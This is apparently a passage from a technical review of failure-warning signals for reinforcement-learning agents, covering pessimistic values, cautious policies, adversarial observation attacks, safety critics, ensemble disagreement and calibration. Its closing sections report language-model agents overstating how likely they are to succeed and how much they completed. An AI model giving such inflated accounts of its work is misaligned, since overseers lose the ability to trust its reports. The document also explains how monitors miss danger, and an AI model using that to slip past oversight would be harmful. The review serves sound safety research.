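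These ablation scores come from single runs and fit poorly with the main results, where the same hopping task averages 101.6 over three runs. If one of those runs had scored 59.3, the other two would have had to average about 123, higher than any score in the main results.

Upadhyay uses the scaled spread only in training and does not test it as an alarm. A live alarm would need three value estimates per step, one from each network in the main experiments. Hoel and colleagues come closer to testing a warning signal with their ensemble threshold, although it uses only the spread, not the pessimistic value.

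### Learning to be cautious

A pessimistic value lowers each action's estimate separately. The k-of-N method instead looks for a policy that does well under the models least favourable to it. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, combine it with an ensemble of networks that predict rewards:

1. Draw N reward models from the ensemble.
2. Score the current policy under each one, and average the k models that give it the lowest scores.
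3. Shift probability toward actions that would have done better under that average.
4. Repeat with a new draw.

As N grows, the k-of-N objective approaches CVaR at the fraction k/N, taken over models instead of chance outcomes. Choosing 1-of-20 optimizes the policy for roughly the worst 5% of models, while 10-of-10 optimizes it for average performance across models.

In the first task, the agent saw pictures of handwritten digits and chose from eleven actions. Ten were the digit labels, which earned 1 point if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh always earned 0.25. The researchers call it asking for help, but to the agent it was only a numbered action. They then showed the trained agent pictures of clothing and letters. For a picture of a boot, one reward model may predict the highest reward for "5" and another for "7", but they should all predict about 0.25 for the eleventh action, which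 makes it the safest choice.

An agent that used a single reward model asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 policy asked on 29% of them when the researchers optimised it for all the pictures together, and on 89% when they optimised it for each picture separately. The separately optimised policy also asked for help on 68% of the letters. The letters it did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits. Optimising for one picture makes the agent more cautious because the method can choose the worst models for that picture.

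On familiar digits, even the most cautious policies asked for help less than 2% of the time, and every policy labelled at least 96.9% correctly. The policies therefore raised few false alarms on familiar pictures and detected many unfamiliar ones, but this experiment doesn't test whether an agent asks for help before making mistakes on familiar tasks.

The second task had no help action. Choosing a higher digit earned more if right and lost more if wrong, so that every label had the same average reward for an agent guessing at random. On images of clothing, the cautious policies chose lower digits, where a mistake loses less. In the third task, help was available only when an extra input was on. The cautious policies often used help when it was available and never chose it when the input was off.

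The agents needed enough data to become cautious. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, even the 1-of-20 policy did not become more cautious, because the networks had not learned that help reliably gives a small reward. With 10% of the digits, the policy became more cautious again.

The last task was a simple driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When the researchers put them on the road, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones drove slower and hit fewer obstacles. The agent had never hit anything on the road, but some reward models extended the penalty for off-road collisions to the road, and the cautious policies took those models into account.

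The method covers uncertainty about rewards but not about what actions do, so it could not prepare the corridor robot for an oily floor. It also uses a table of states and exact calculations, which would not scale to a large task. In the digit task, each policy takes 100 rounds of optimisation, and a 1-of-20 policy uses 2,000 reward networks. The networks need training only once, but reaching the 89% rate requires running the optimisation separately for every picture.

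### Disturbances

Sensor noise or a deliberate attack can make an agent misread its situation. If the resulting error stays within a known limit, the agent can calculate each action's lowest value over all the true states that fit its observation. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor might report the wrong lane. Turning toward the drop has a value of −3.44 from the wall lane but −100 from the other lane, so its worst-case value is −100 whichever lane the sensor reports. Driving forward has a value of −2.71 in both lanes, so it is still the best choice.

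With cameras or other continuous sensors, there are too many possible states to check. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a guaranteed lower bound instead. They start from the range of possible inputs and work out the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. Many of the network's units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If a unit's input could be either, the method replaces this bent response with straight lines above and below it. The final bound for an action is then simple to calculate:

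lower bound = A·s + b − ‖ε ∘ A‖

Here s is the observation, A and b come from the network's weights, and ε is the limit for each sensor reading. The last term multiplies each limit by how sensitive the bound is to that reading and combines the results, so the bound is lower when uncertain readings matter more.

In a simulation of a robot avoiding pedestrians, choosing the action with the highest lower bound reduced collisions under both noise and attacks. When the limit was too wide, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. In a pole-balancing task, noise reduced an ordinary agent's score from 199 to 141, and the defence raised it to 180.

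The guarantee covers the network's output, not the real return, so if the network wrongly values a disastrous action at 5, the action's bound may still be 4.9. Calculating the bounds requires access to the network's weights and a realistic limit on the disturbance. One pass with bounds took about 2 milliseconds instead of 1, and a full decision took about 20 milliseconds because the program handled the 11 actions one at a time. Lütjens and colleagues use the bounds to choose actions but do not test whether a low bound predicts a failure.

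*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) uses a simpler approximation for drones with unreliable GPS. It treats the value function as linear near the current reading, which gives a formula for the worst-case value. The paper also derives a limit on the approximation error for value functions that are smooth enough.

### Training for attacks at every step

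These bounds cover an error in the current observation, but an attacker can alter every later one too. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, account for this with a method called WocaR-RL. It trains a second critic on the target

r + γ min Q(s′,a′)

The minimum covers only the actions that an altered observation could make the policy take. Suppose the next state's four actions have worst-case values of −3, −4, −5 and −100, the reward for the current step is −1, and γ is 0.9. If an attacker can induce only the first two actions, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6. If the attacker can also induce the last one, the target is −91. Riskiness would count the last action in both cases.

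Liang and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, repeated updates converge to the policy's true value under the worst possible attack. In practice, they use bounds on the network's outputs to estimate which actions an attack could cause. The resulting set may include actions that no real attack could cause, which makes the value estimate more pessimistic.

Training then favours actions with a high value under attack as well as a high ordinary value. It also penalises the policy if small changes to the observation would change its behaviour, with a larger penalty in states with high riskiness.

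The table shows average scores in two Atari games. The attacker, a program trained to reduce the agent's reward, could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN are earlier defences that focus on keeping the network's outputs stable.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, attacked | Bank Heist, no attack | Bank Heist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | −19.0 | 1,308 | 102 |
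| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 18.7 | 1,245 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 13.2 | 1,178 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 19.7 | 1,220 | 754 |

In Bank Heist, WocaR-DQN scored 7% lower than the ordinary agent under normal conditions and seven times as high under attack. Training took about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN. The trained agent needs no extra computation to act, but using the second critic as an alarm would add one network pass per step.

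Nobody has shown that this critic would make a good alarm. Liang and colleagues found that its estimates followed the same trend during training as the actual rewards under attack on two simulated walking robots. But both could rise as the agent improved even if the estimates couldn't identify the dangerous moments within a run. The estimates were also on a different scale from the rewards, so a supervisor could not read them as expected losses.

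### Worst-case reasoning in training or in operation

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested whether worst-case reasoning helps more during training or when the agent acts. Their agent keeps a list of the possible true states that fit everything it has observed and done, and it chooses the action whose worst-case value over that list is highest. They trained agents with and without worst-case values in the learning target, then tested each with and without this rule for choosing actions.

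Most of the protection came from the rule. On a small grid with 500 random starts per method, adding the rule improved the worst result for 90% of the agents trained with worst-case targets and 76% of the others. In a pole-balancing task, random sensor noise cut an ordinary agent's score from 500 to 291, and adding the rule restored it to 500 without further training.

This doesn't contradict the WocaR-RL results, because WocaR-RL also trains the policy to keep its behaviour stable. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test WocaR-RL, but their results suggest that pessimistic values help little if the agent then chooses actions as if its observation were accurate.

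The worst-case rule took 2.3 to 34 times as long per decision as an ordinary agent. It was also far too cautious on the small grid. With no attacker present, ordinary agents scored 7 on average, while agents trained with worst-case targets and using the rule scored −687, and about 70% of their runs reached the 1,000-step limit. The agent usually could not rule out three or four nearby cells, and some of these were close to a bomb.

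Venkatesh and colleagues suggest applying the rule only when the list of possible states is long or the margin between the top actions is small, but they have not tested this. Relying on the margin would be risky, because an attacker could choose an observation that gives the wrong action a large margin.

### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the chance that the agent will break a safety rule in the future. It is not a worst-case estimate, because it averages over chance, but it measures danger directly. *Recovery RL* (2020) defines it as

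Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′,a′)]

where c is 1 if the current state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over what happens next. The critic learns from recorded steps with labels for violations, as *MESA* (2021) describes. It can therefore cover harms that the reward leaves out, such as pushing the toolbox over the edge, if someone labels them as violations. A harm that never appears in the records is still invisible.

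Because of the discount factor, the output is not a plain probability. With γ = 0.9, a certain violation ten steps away scores 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of one now. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues more broadly that many learned safety scores don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that the agent explores cautiously. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a safety critic with a worst case over chance by learning quantiles of future safety costs and calculating the CVaR of those costs. Altered observations can also mislead a safe agent. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) derives an upper limit on the resulting safety cost. The limit rises with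 the size of the alteration and with how sharply the policy reacts to small changes in its observations.

Of these methods, safety critics are the closest to a working alarm. A basic critic takes one extra network pass per step, and *Recovery RL* uses the critic's estimate to determine when a separate recovery policy takes over. *ReAP* (2026) tests a related idea as a runtime alarm for robots. One part of the system detects a failure in progress, another predicts risk a fixed number of steps ahead from the robot's actions, and either can raise the alarm. Scores vary between stages of a task even when the robot succeeds, so the system uses thresholds that are based on successful runs and change over time.

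Other monitors rely less on a learned score. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns a model of how the system moves between states, and reports that its warnings are more accurate and more cautious than those from methods without such a model. In *Certify, Then Select* (2026), a robot checks its planned movements against limits on how far it and nearby hazards could stray from their predicted paths. A learned critic can influence which movement the robot chooses, but even a completely wrong critic can't make an approved step unsafe as long as the limits hold.

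An accurate alarm may still be useless if the response to it doesn't help. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by returning a robot and its policy to a saved state, trying different interventions, and comparing how much it takes to finish the task after each one.

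## Disagreement between models as a sign of unfamiliar conditions

Action probabilities and action values usually come from a single network, which is one of many functions that would fit the training data. The others might give quite different outputs in situations the data did not cover, but one network's outputs can't reveal that disagreement. If the corridor robot meets a ramp for the first time, its network still outputs a value for every action, and the gap between the best and worst values may be large or small by chance.

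Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that the entropy of one policy cannot measure epistemic uncertainty, though it may happen to rise where knowledge is missing. They tested a robot policy on ten household tasks, seven of which had no training demonstrations. Its sampled movements varied more on those seven, and their entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the shortage of demonstrations. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for disagreement between two policies.

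An ensemble of separately trained networks, like those used to compute pessimistic values, shows some of the different ways to fit the data. Each network may also learn from a different sample of the data. Training pushes the networks toward the same outputs where data are plentiful, but not where data are thin, so a supervisor can use their disagreement directly as a warning.

Sequeira and Gervasio turn disagreement into a familiarity score, using K models that each predict the next state:

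F = 1 − (2/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the next state that model i predicts, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. If three models' predictions are all 0.3 apart, the six ordered pairs add up to 1.8, and F is 1 − (2/9) × 1.8 = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1. F can't reach its nominal minimum of −1 because each model's distance from itself is zero. The actual minimum is −0.33 for three models and −0.6 for five, so an alarm threshold chosen for one size of ensemble may not suit another. Sequeira and Gervasio use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so predictions of (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as identical.

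Of the three agents, only Hopper had the necessary ensemble, because its training method already involved learning several models of the environment. Its average familiarity was close to 1, as one would expect in the conditions it trained in. The study did not include unfamiliar conditions.

### Two assumptions

An alarm based on disagreement between models depends on two assumptions: that the models disagree widely where training data were thin, and that a new condition in the world produces an unusual input to them. Khan and Šiljak (2026) observe in *Nothing to Disagree About* that the earlier work they examined states only the first explicitly.

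A ramp in a camera image satisfies the second assumption, but a film of oil that looks like dry floor does not, at least until the robot begins to slide. Once it slides, successive images differ from those it would have recorded on a dry floor, so models that take several images as input could in principle respond.

### A robot that pushes a block

Khan and Šiljak tested whether they do. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed, previously trained image encoder converts each camera image into numerical features. A predictor then predicts the next image's features from those of the last three images, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action. It gets information about the block only from the images. The ensemble had three predictors of the same design.

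Feature error doesn't measure how far the block is from where the model placed it, so the researchers trained a separate probe to convert features into a block position. They measured physical error as the distance in pixels between that position and the true one in the simulator.

In familiar conditions, disagreement predicted this error fairly well one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the predictors continued from their own outputs, without new images, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. Planning programs compare possible actions using such imagined sequences, so the signal is weakest for the predictions a planner would use.

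The researchers then changed the environment partway through a run. For each condition, they compared 200 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but only one included the change. The predictors received real images at every step. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its level in the unchanged run. Surprise is the gap between the predicted and actual features of the next image.

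| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The figures for the shove come from the step when it happened, before the displaced block appeared in the predictors' input, so disagreement could not have changed yet. Two steps later, when the images showed the block's new position, disagreement was 0.74 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level, more than any change in friction did.

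Disagreement between the models would have been a misleading alarm, because it would have given a supervisor fewer warnings after conditions changed. With a threshold that 5% of unchanged runs would cross, it flagged 2% of runs on the slippery floor and 3% after the shove.

The block's movement doesn't explain why disagreement fell on the slippery floor. Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more, and the block moved almost twice as far per step on that floor. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement was still lower on the slippery floor in all five groups, from the smallest movements to the largest. They did discard another apparent result, a decline in disagreement as friction increased, because most of that decline came from the block moving less at high friction.

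### Why the predictors agreed

Either the image features contained no trace of the slippery floor, or the predictors made no use of it. A simple classifier that received the same three-image features could tell slippery runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, so at least some of the information was there. (The classifier may have relied on where the block ended up instead of how it moved, which the researchers acknowledge.)

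They then removed every sign of movement by replacing the two older images with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, the block typically travelled 46 pixels across the three images, so this should have made prediction much harder. Yet the prediction error rose by less than 3% for the three predictors and fell slightly for the original published model. Replacing the older images with images from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictions therefore depended on what the older images contained, but hardly at all on how the block had moved between them.

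The training data explain why. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the next action almost determine what follows. Friction also never varied in training. A predictor could therefore fit the data very well without using the block's motion, and all three apparently did. On the slippery floor they made the same mistake, so they didn't disagree.

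For this reason Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more diverse ensemble would help, though they have not tested this. Different starting weights change how a predictor extrapolates from the information it uses, but can't supply information that none of the predictors use. The argument is convincing for extra predictors with the same design and training data, but weaker for predictors with different designs or training data, because some of those might learn to use the block's motion.

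Their preferred remedy is a predictor that infers the current dynamics from recent experience. They cite a legged robot that estimates friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of its own movements. Training with varied friction would probably also solve the slippery-floor problem, but the next unfamiliar condition could involve something else that never varied in training.

The experiment covers one task and one ensemble of three predictors, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. The published model also ignores the block's motion, which supports the diagnosis. But disagreement cannot be measured in a single model, so the evidence for the fall in disagreement comes only from the ensemble. Better-trained predictors might produce different alarm rates.

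### Agreement in imagined futures

Two earlier studies had found that agreement between models can be misleading. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-type agents, which learn a compact model of the world from images and then practise inside it. They trained five extra networks to predict one step ahead and used disagreement between these networks as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. They had the agent's model predict 50 steps from both familiar and unfamiliar starting points, then carried out the same actions in the simulator.

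The imagined body positions drifted increasingly far from the real ones, but disagreement between the models did not rise accordingly. It stayed low throughout from familiar starts and quickly dropped to the same level from unfamiliar ones. Berger and colleagues think that imagined sequences move toward states that were common in training, whether or not the real robot would reach them. These states often belong to successful behaviour, which would explain why the model also predicted too much reward. An ensemble that worked directly from joint positions and speeds gave unstable predictions and showed high disagreement after an unfamiliar start, as the theory predicts.

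Some of the drop in disagreement from unfamiliar starts would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose those starts for their high disagreement. That selection can't explain why disagreement from familiar starts stayed low while errors grew. Khan and Šiljak did not find the same drift in their own model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps, but it was still a poor way to distinguish large errors from small ones.

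Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors that also shared a fixed image encoder, on a simulated running robot. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy, but 0.027 when they were random. Disagreement was therefore nearly useless as a sign of error further from the training data, where a supervisor would need it more. Even the higher figure may overstate the signal's value, because Vakalis measured errors in features, and Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranks feature errors far better than physical errors.

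The result was better for two other types of world model, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 over a mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This helped slightly with the first type of model but lowered the correlations for the other two to 0.756 and 0.388.

### Surprise

Surprise did respond to the slippery floor, and it needs only one predictor, but it can be computed only after the step. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, it flagged 85% of the runs with a shove after the shove had happened, at a threshold that 5% of unchanged runs would cross.

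They measured surprise about images. An agent that has no model of its environment can use the temporal-difference error instead, which measures surprise about value:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the same gap that UNIQ measures on its held-out records. Sequeira and Gervasio call it incongruity and divide it by the range of rewards in the task. Its sign matters because unexpectedly good events also produce a large gap. Their StarCraft agent had high incongruity both when it received aircraft and when the enemy received reinforcements.

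Suppose the corridor robot is on oil, beside the drop and three steps from the dock, and tries to drive forward. Three outcomes are equally likely:

| Outcome | Temporal-difference error | Divided by the reward range of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves forward as expected | 0 | 0 |
| Slips into the wall lane | −0.73 | −0.007 |
| Slips over the edge | −97.3 | −0.98 |

The slip into the wall lane is the only useful warning, since it reveals the oil while the robot is still intact. But the temporal-difference error is tiny at that point because the robot has lost only one step. A prediction of the robot's position would be off by a whole lane, so the error in predicting the next state is the better signal here. Temporal-difference error is more useful when the unexpected change affects the reward but not how the robot moves.

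*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a similar case with a simulated car. A slippery zone made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as it had in any of the 1,500 training runs, yet ensemble disagreement stayed low across the map. A second method compared the estimated safety value with its own training target, much as temporal-difference error does. Both numbers depended on the same faulty world model, so they could agree while being wrong. In the paper's example, safety systems based on these two signals let the car hit an obstacle.

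Their own system uses the recent gaps between predicted and observed states to set a radius around the next predicted state. It then finds the worst-case (lowest) safety value within that radius, and a backup policy takes over if this value is too low. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, the radius widened and the backup policy steered the car away in time. The method works if the first errors come before the harm, but for the corridor robot beside the drop, the first error may not appear until it falls.

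### Where disagreement helps

The most encouraging results come from robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes two copies of such a policy on the same data in different orders. Each copy generates a movement by gradually reshaping random noise. The method measures how differently the two copies would reshape the same partly formed movement, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold taken from successful runs.

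Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Across two simulated settings and a real robot arm, disagreement between models reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, 8 points more than the best alternative. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar images. Disagreement was less likely than these detectors to raise an alarm about an unfamiliar object in the background, which a robot can often cope with.

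Training a second large policy takes a lot of computation, so Römer and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the first policy's weights. The table shows the results on the real robot.

| Source of disagreement | Balanced accuracy | Time per decision, compared with the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 78% | 2.48 times |
| Two policies | 73% | 1.53 times |
| Two policies, shortened calculation | 70% | 1.19 times |
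| One policy and a noisy copy, shortened calculation | 68% | 1.17 times |

When both use the same shortened calculation, the noisy copy is only 2 points worse than a second policy. It takes almost as long to run, so its advantage is that it doesn't require training a second policy.

Lee and Har (2026) developed this idea further in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They made four altered copies of a policy by adding small random changes to some of its weights, and kept each copy fixed for a whole run. The original and its copies started from the same random noise, so any difference in the movements they proposed came from the weights. Only the original policy controlled the robot.

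The altered-weights method detected failed runs with an average AUROC of 0.866 across 6,000 simulated runs with changed positions, surroundings or objects. Measuring the variance among several movements drawn from the unaltered policy gave 0.814 and was worse in all twelve settings. The lowest AUROC for altered weights was 0.640, in a setting where objects had moved and the policy failed in 79% of runs.

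This is decent evidence that changing the weights adds something to repeated sampling, but weaker evidence that a warning must involve disagreement between models. An entropy measure calculated from the same samples of the unaltered policy averaged 0.843 and beat altered weights in six of the twelve settings. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because each run is scored by its highest value at any step, and failed runs often continue to the time limit, which gives them more chances to reach a high value.

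Lee and Har tested a real robot arm that had learned to pick up a green cup on 50 attempts with a black one. Randomly altering the model's weights scored 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The results also depended on the size of the random changes. In a preliminary test, AUROC was 0.750 at the best setting and 0.400, worse than guessing, when the changes were three times as large. Altering the weights needs no further training, but choosing the setting required ten failed runs on the real robot.

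Nearly all the changes in these tests, such as new objects, new positions or a different background, were visible to the policy's cameras. The successes therefore do not contradict the slippery-floor case, where the rules of motion changed and the predictors did not use the evidence.

Keller and colleagues examined what disagreement between two policies had detected on a standard set of simulated tasks. Ranking the tasks by disagreement gave a correlation of 0.75 with their success, but ranking them by number of training demonstrations gave 0.82. Within a single task, where the number of demonstrations cannot help predict failure, disagreement predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.55. No signal could have done very well there, because much of the variation in results came from chance differences between repeated attempts from the same starting position. The AUROC rose to 0.75 when the researchers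 altered the images and instructions.

They also built a faster substitute that measures how far the policy's internal features are from those of its training examples. One version matched two-policy disagreement at ranking tasks and scored 500 starting positions in 0.8 minutes instead of 38.8. Another scored 0.79 within tasks on the altered images and instructions. Both versions measure unfamiliarity rather than danger. Among the changes that the second version detected almost perfectly, some reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the robot fail every time.

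## Calibration: do the numbers mean what they say?

Entropy, riskiness and disagreement can all rank steps usefully even if their values don't match the actual chances of failure. A ranking is enough for a supervisor who has time to check 5% of steps, because they can check the 5% with the highest scores. But a supervisor who wants to step in whenever the chance of failure exceeds 20% also needs to know which score corresponds to that chance. If the true chances of failure at three steps are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the agent reports 1%, 3% and 6%, the ranking is perfect, but an alarm set at 20% would miss the second and third steps.

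What calibration would mean depends on the number:

| Number | Literal meaning | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Action probability | How often the agent chooses the action | The agent's own choices, which match automatically |
| State or action value | Average return from this point | The returns that follow |
| Predicted next state | How likely each outcome is | The outcomes that follow |
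| Stated chance of success | Share of such attempts that succeed | The results of the attempts |
| Riskiness | Loss from taking the worst action instead of the best | Returns after forcing the agent to take each one |
| Disagreement | Spread among several models' predictions | Nothing directly |

Action probabilities describe only how often the agent chooses each action, so a researcher who wants to relate them to correctness has to label each action right or wrong and fit a curve from probability to correctness. The result depends on the labels. Disagreement needs a similar conversion before anyone can read it as an error or a failure rate. Grushin and colleagues' curves do this by mapping a gap in values or log-probabilities to a measured loss.

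### Why learned values run high

Q-learning tends to overestimate returns because noise inflates the highest of several estimates, as it does in riskiness. With four equally good actions and independent errors of 5 points, the highest estimate is about 5.1 points too high on average. Q-learning uses this estimate in its training target, so with γ = 0.9 the value of the previous action is 4.6 points too high. The inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states. If every step added fresh errors of this size and nothing corrected them, values in a very long task would settle about 46 points too high.

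Overestimation shrinks with more experience and grows with more actions. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple game with k actions, the overestimate after n episodes is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves this lower bound, while going from 4 actions to 18 roughly triples it.

The standard correction, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value:

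target for Q₁ = r + γ Q₂(s′, argmax Q₁(s′,a′))

Here argmax means the action with the highest estimate. If the two sets have independent errors, the second is no more likely to overestimate an action because the first does.

Double DQN applies part of this idea to neural networks by using an older copy of the same network as the second set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Double DQN cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games. But a network and its older copy share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) therefore trains two value functions on different batches of experience, and each evaluates the actions the other picks. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47 of 57 Atari games.

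Another correction takes the lower of two estimates, which *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes as a conservative target. This can overcorrect, because if two estimates are each right on average, with independent errors of 5 points, the lower one is on average 2.8 points too low. The direction of the error depends on the training method, so a supervisor can't assume that a modern agent's values are too high.

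If every value is too high by the same amount, riskiness and the ranking of states don't change. But the error matters to a supervisor who steps in when the expected return falls below a fixed limit, such as −20 points.

In offline learning, errors need not be uniform. According to the economics survey, an incomplete set of records is consistent with infinitely many value functions. A network can fit the records almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about states and actions outside them, so a low training error is poor evidence that its values are calibrated. Taking the maximum over estimated values then favours overrated actions, and no new experience corrects the estimates.

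### Recalibrating values after training

Checking offline values has a further difficulty, because the records usually come from a different policy and don't show the returns that the new policy would earn. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by checking one step at a time. They call a value function v Bellman calibrated if

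v(s) = average of r + γv(s′) over all states with the same predicted value as s

Calibration requires, for example, that among all the states to which a network assigns a value of 10, the target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) averages 10. This requirement is weak because a network can meet it and still be wrong about every one of those states. If half of them have a target of 2 and the other half a target of 18, the average is still 10.

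Their method corrects a trained value function without retraining it. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Set aside recorded steps that the network did not train on.
2. Sort them into bins by the value that the network predicts for the starting state.
3. For each step, calculate the reward plus the discounted current value of the next state. If the records come from another policy, adjust for the difference.
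4. Replace the value of each bin with the average of these targets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new values, keeping the bins fixed.

Repeating the correction matters because the targets contain value estimates that also need correcting. Suppose a network estimates the value of a group of states at 20, each step there earns an average reward of 1, and the next state is always in the same group. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first pass gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, the second gives 18.1, and further passes approach the true value of 10.

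Wide bins discard information, and narrow ones contain too few steps for a reliable average. The version that van der Laan and Kallus recommend chooses the bins from the data. It first fits a curve that never falls as the predicted value rises, then makes each flat stretch a bin.

The test used records of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Networks were trained to estimate action values for eleven policies, with 20 random splits of the data. Each split used 60% of the runs for training, 20% for recalibration and 20% for testing. The recommended version reduced calibration error to 78.7% of its original level by one estimate and 77.1% by another.

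The correction barely improved accuracy. The average squared gap between each value and its one-step target rose by 0.2%, while the error in predicting a policy's overall return fell by 2.2%. Simpler corrections, such as a straight line, could make calibration worse. The correction helped more when the researchers deliberately stopped training early, because this left more error in the scale of the values for it to remove.

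Their theory explains why calibration and accuracy can come apart. They prove that

value error ≤ [√C/(1 − γ)] × (calibration error + refinement error)

C measures how far the policy moves away from the states in the data. Refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible conversion of the old predictions into new ones. If the network gives a safe state and a dangerous state the same value, no conversion can separate them.

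It is doubtful that recalibration would correct the riskiness measure, because the Hopper correction uses only actions that appear in the records, and the worst action rarely does. The worst action's corrected value would be based on other actions, in other states, that happened to have similar predicted values.

Recalibration in reinforcement learning began with predictions of the next state rather than values. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) added a calibration step to the training of agents that plan with a learned model. Each time the model trained on new data, they fitted a correction to its probabilities using data it had not seen. On a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, their agent matched the best previous results with half as much experience. A supervisor needs both calibration and sharpness, which is how close the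 probabilities are to 0 or 1, but Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters more for planning.

### Stated confidence in language-model agents

A language-model agent can state its chance of completing a task, and this estimate is easy to check against the result. Most of the evidence comes from asking existing models for such estimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began tended to rank tasks by likelihood of success better than a standard review of the finished work did, although the review had more information. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

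*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) compares eight models acting as embodied agents. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. Their forecasts became more accurate as the work progressed, but when the task was over, all eight still overestimated how much they had completed.

Reinforcement learning can contribute to this overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, cites earlier evidence that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. Under such a reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than no answer, and the score is the same whether the agent states a confidence of 10% or 99%. The paper adds a reward for calibration but always gives a correct run a higher total reward than an incorrect one, so that an agent can't score higher by failing and correctly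 predicting its failure than by succeeding. It reports better calibration and failure detection.

### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose an agent has a calibrated confidence of 98% at each of twenty steps. Multiplying these gives 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%, but this is the chance of completing the task only if errors are independent and the agent can't undo them. The chance could be as high as 98% if the errors all occur in the same runs, or as low as 60% if no run contains more than one. If the agent can undo its errors, these limits don't apply.

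Lin and colleagues give a simple proof that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated episode. Each of two steps succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is calibrated for both. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. The product of the confidences is 25% in both cases. For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, where both must succeed,

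P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. The coin examples are the extremes, with ρ = 1 and ρ = −1.

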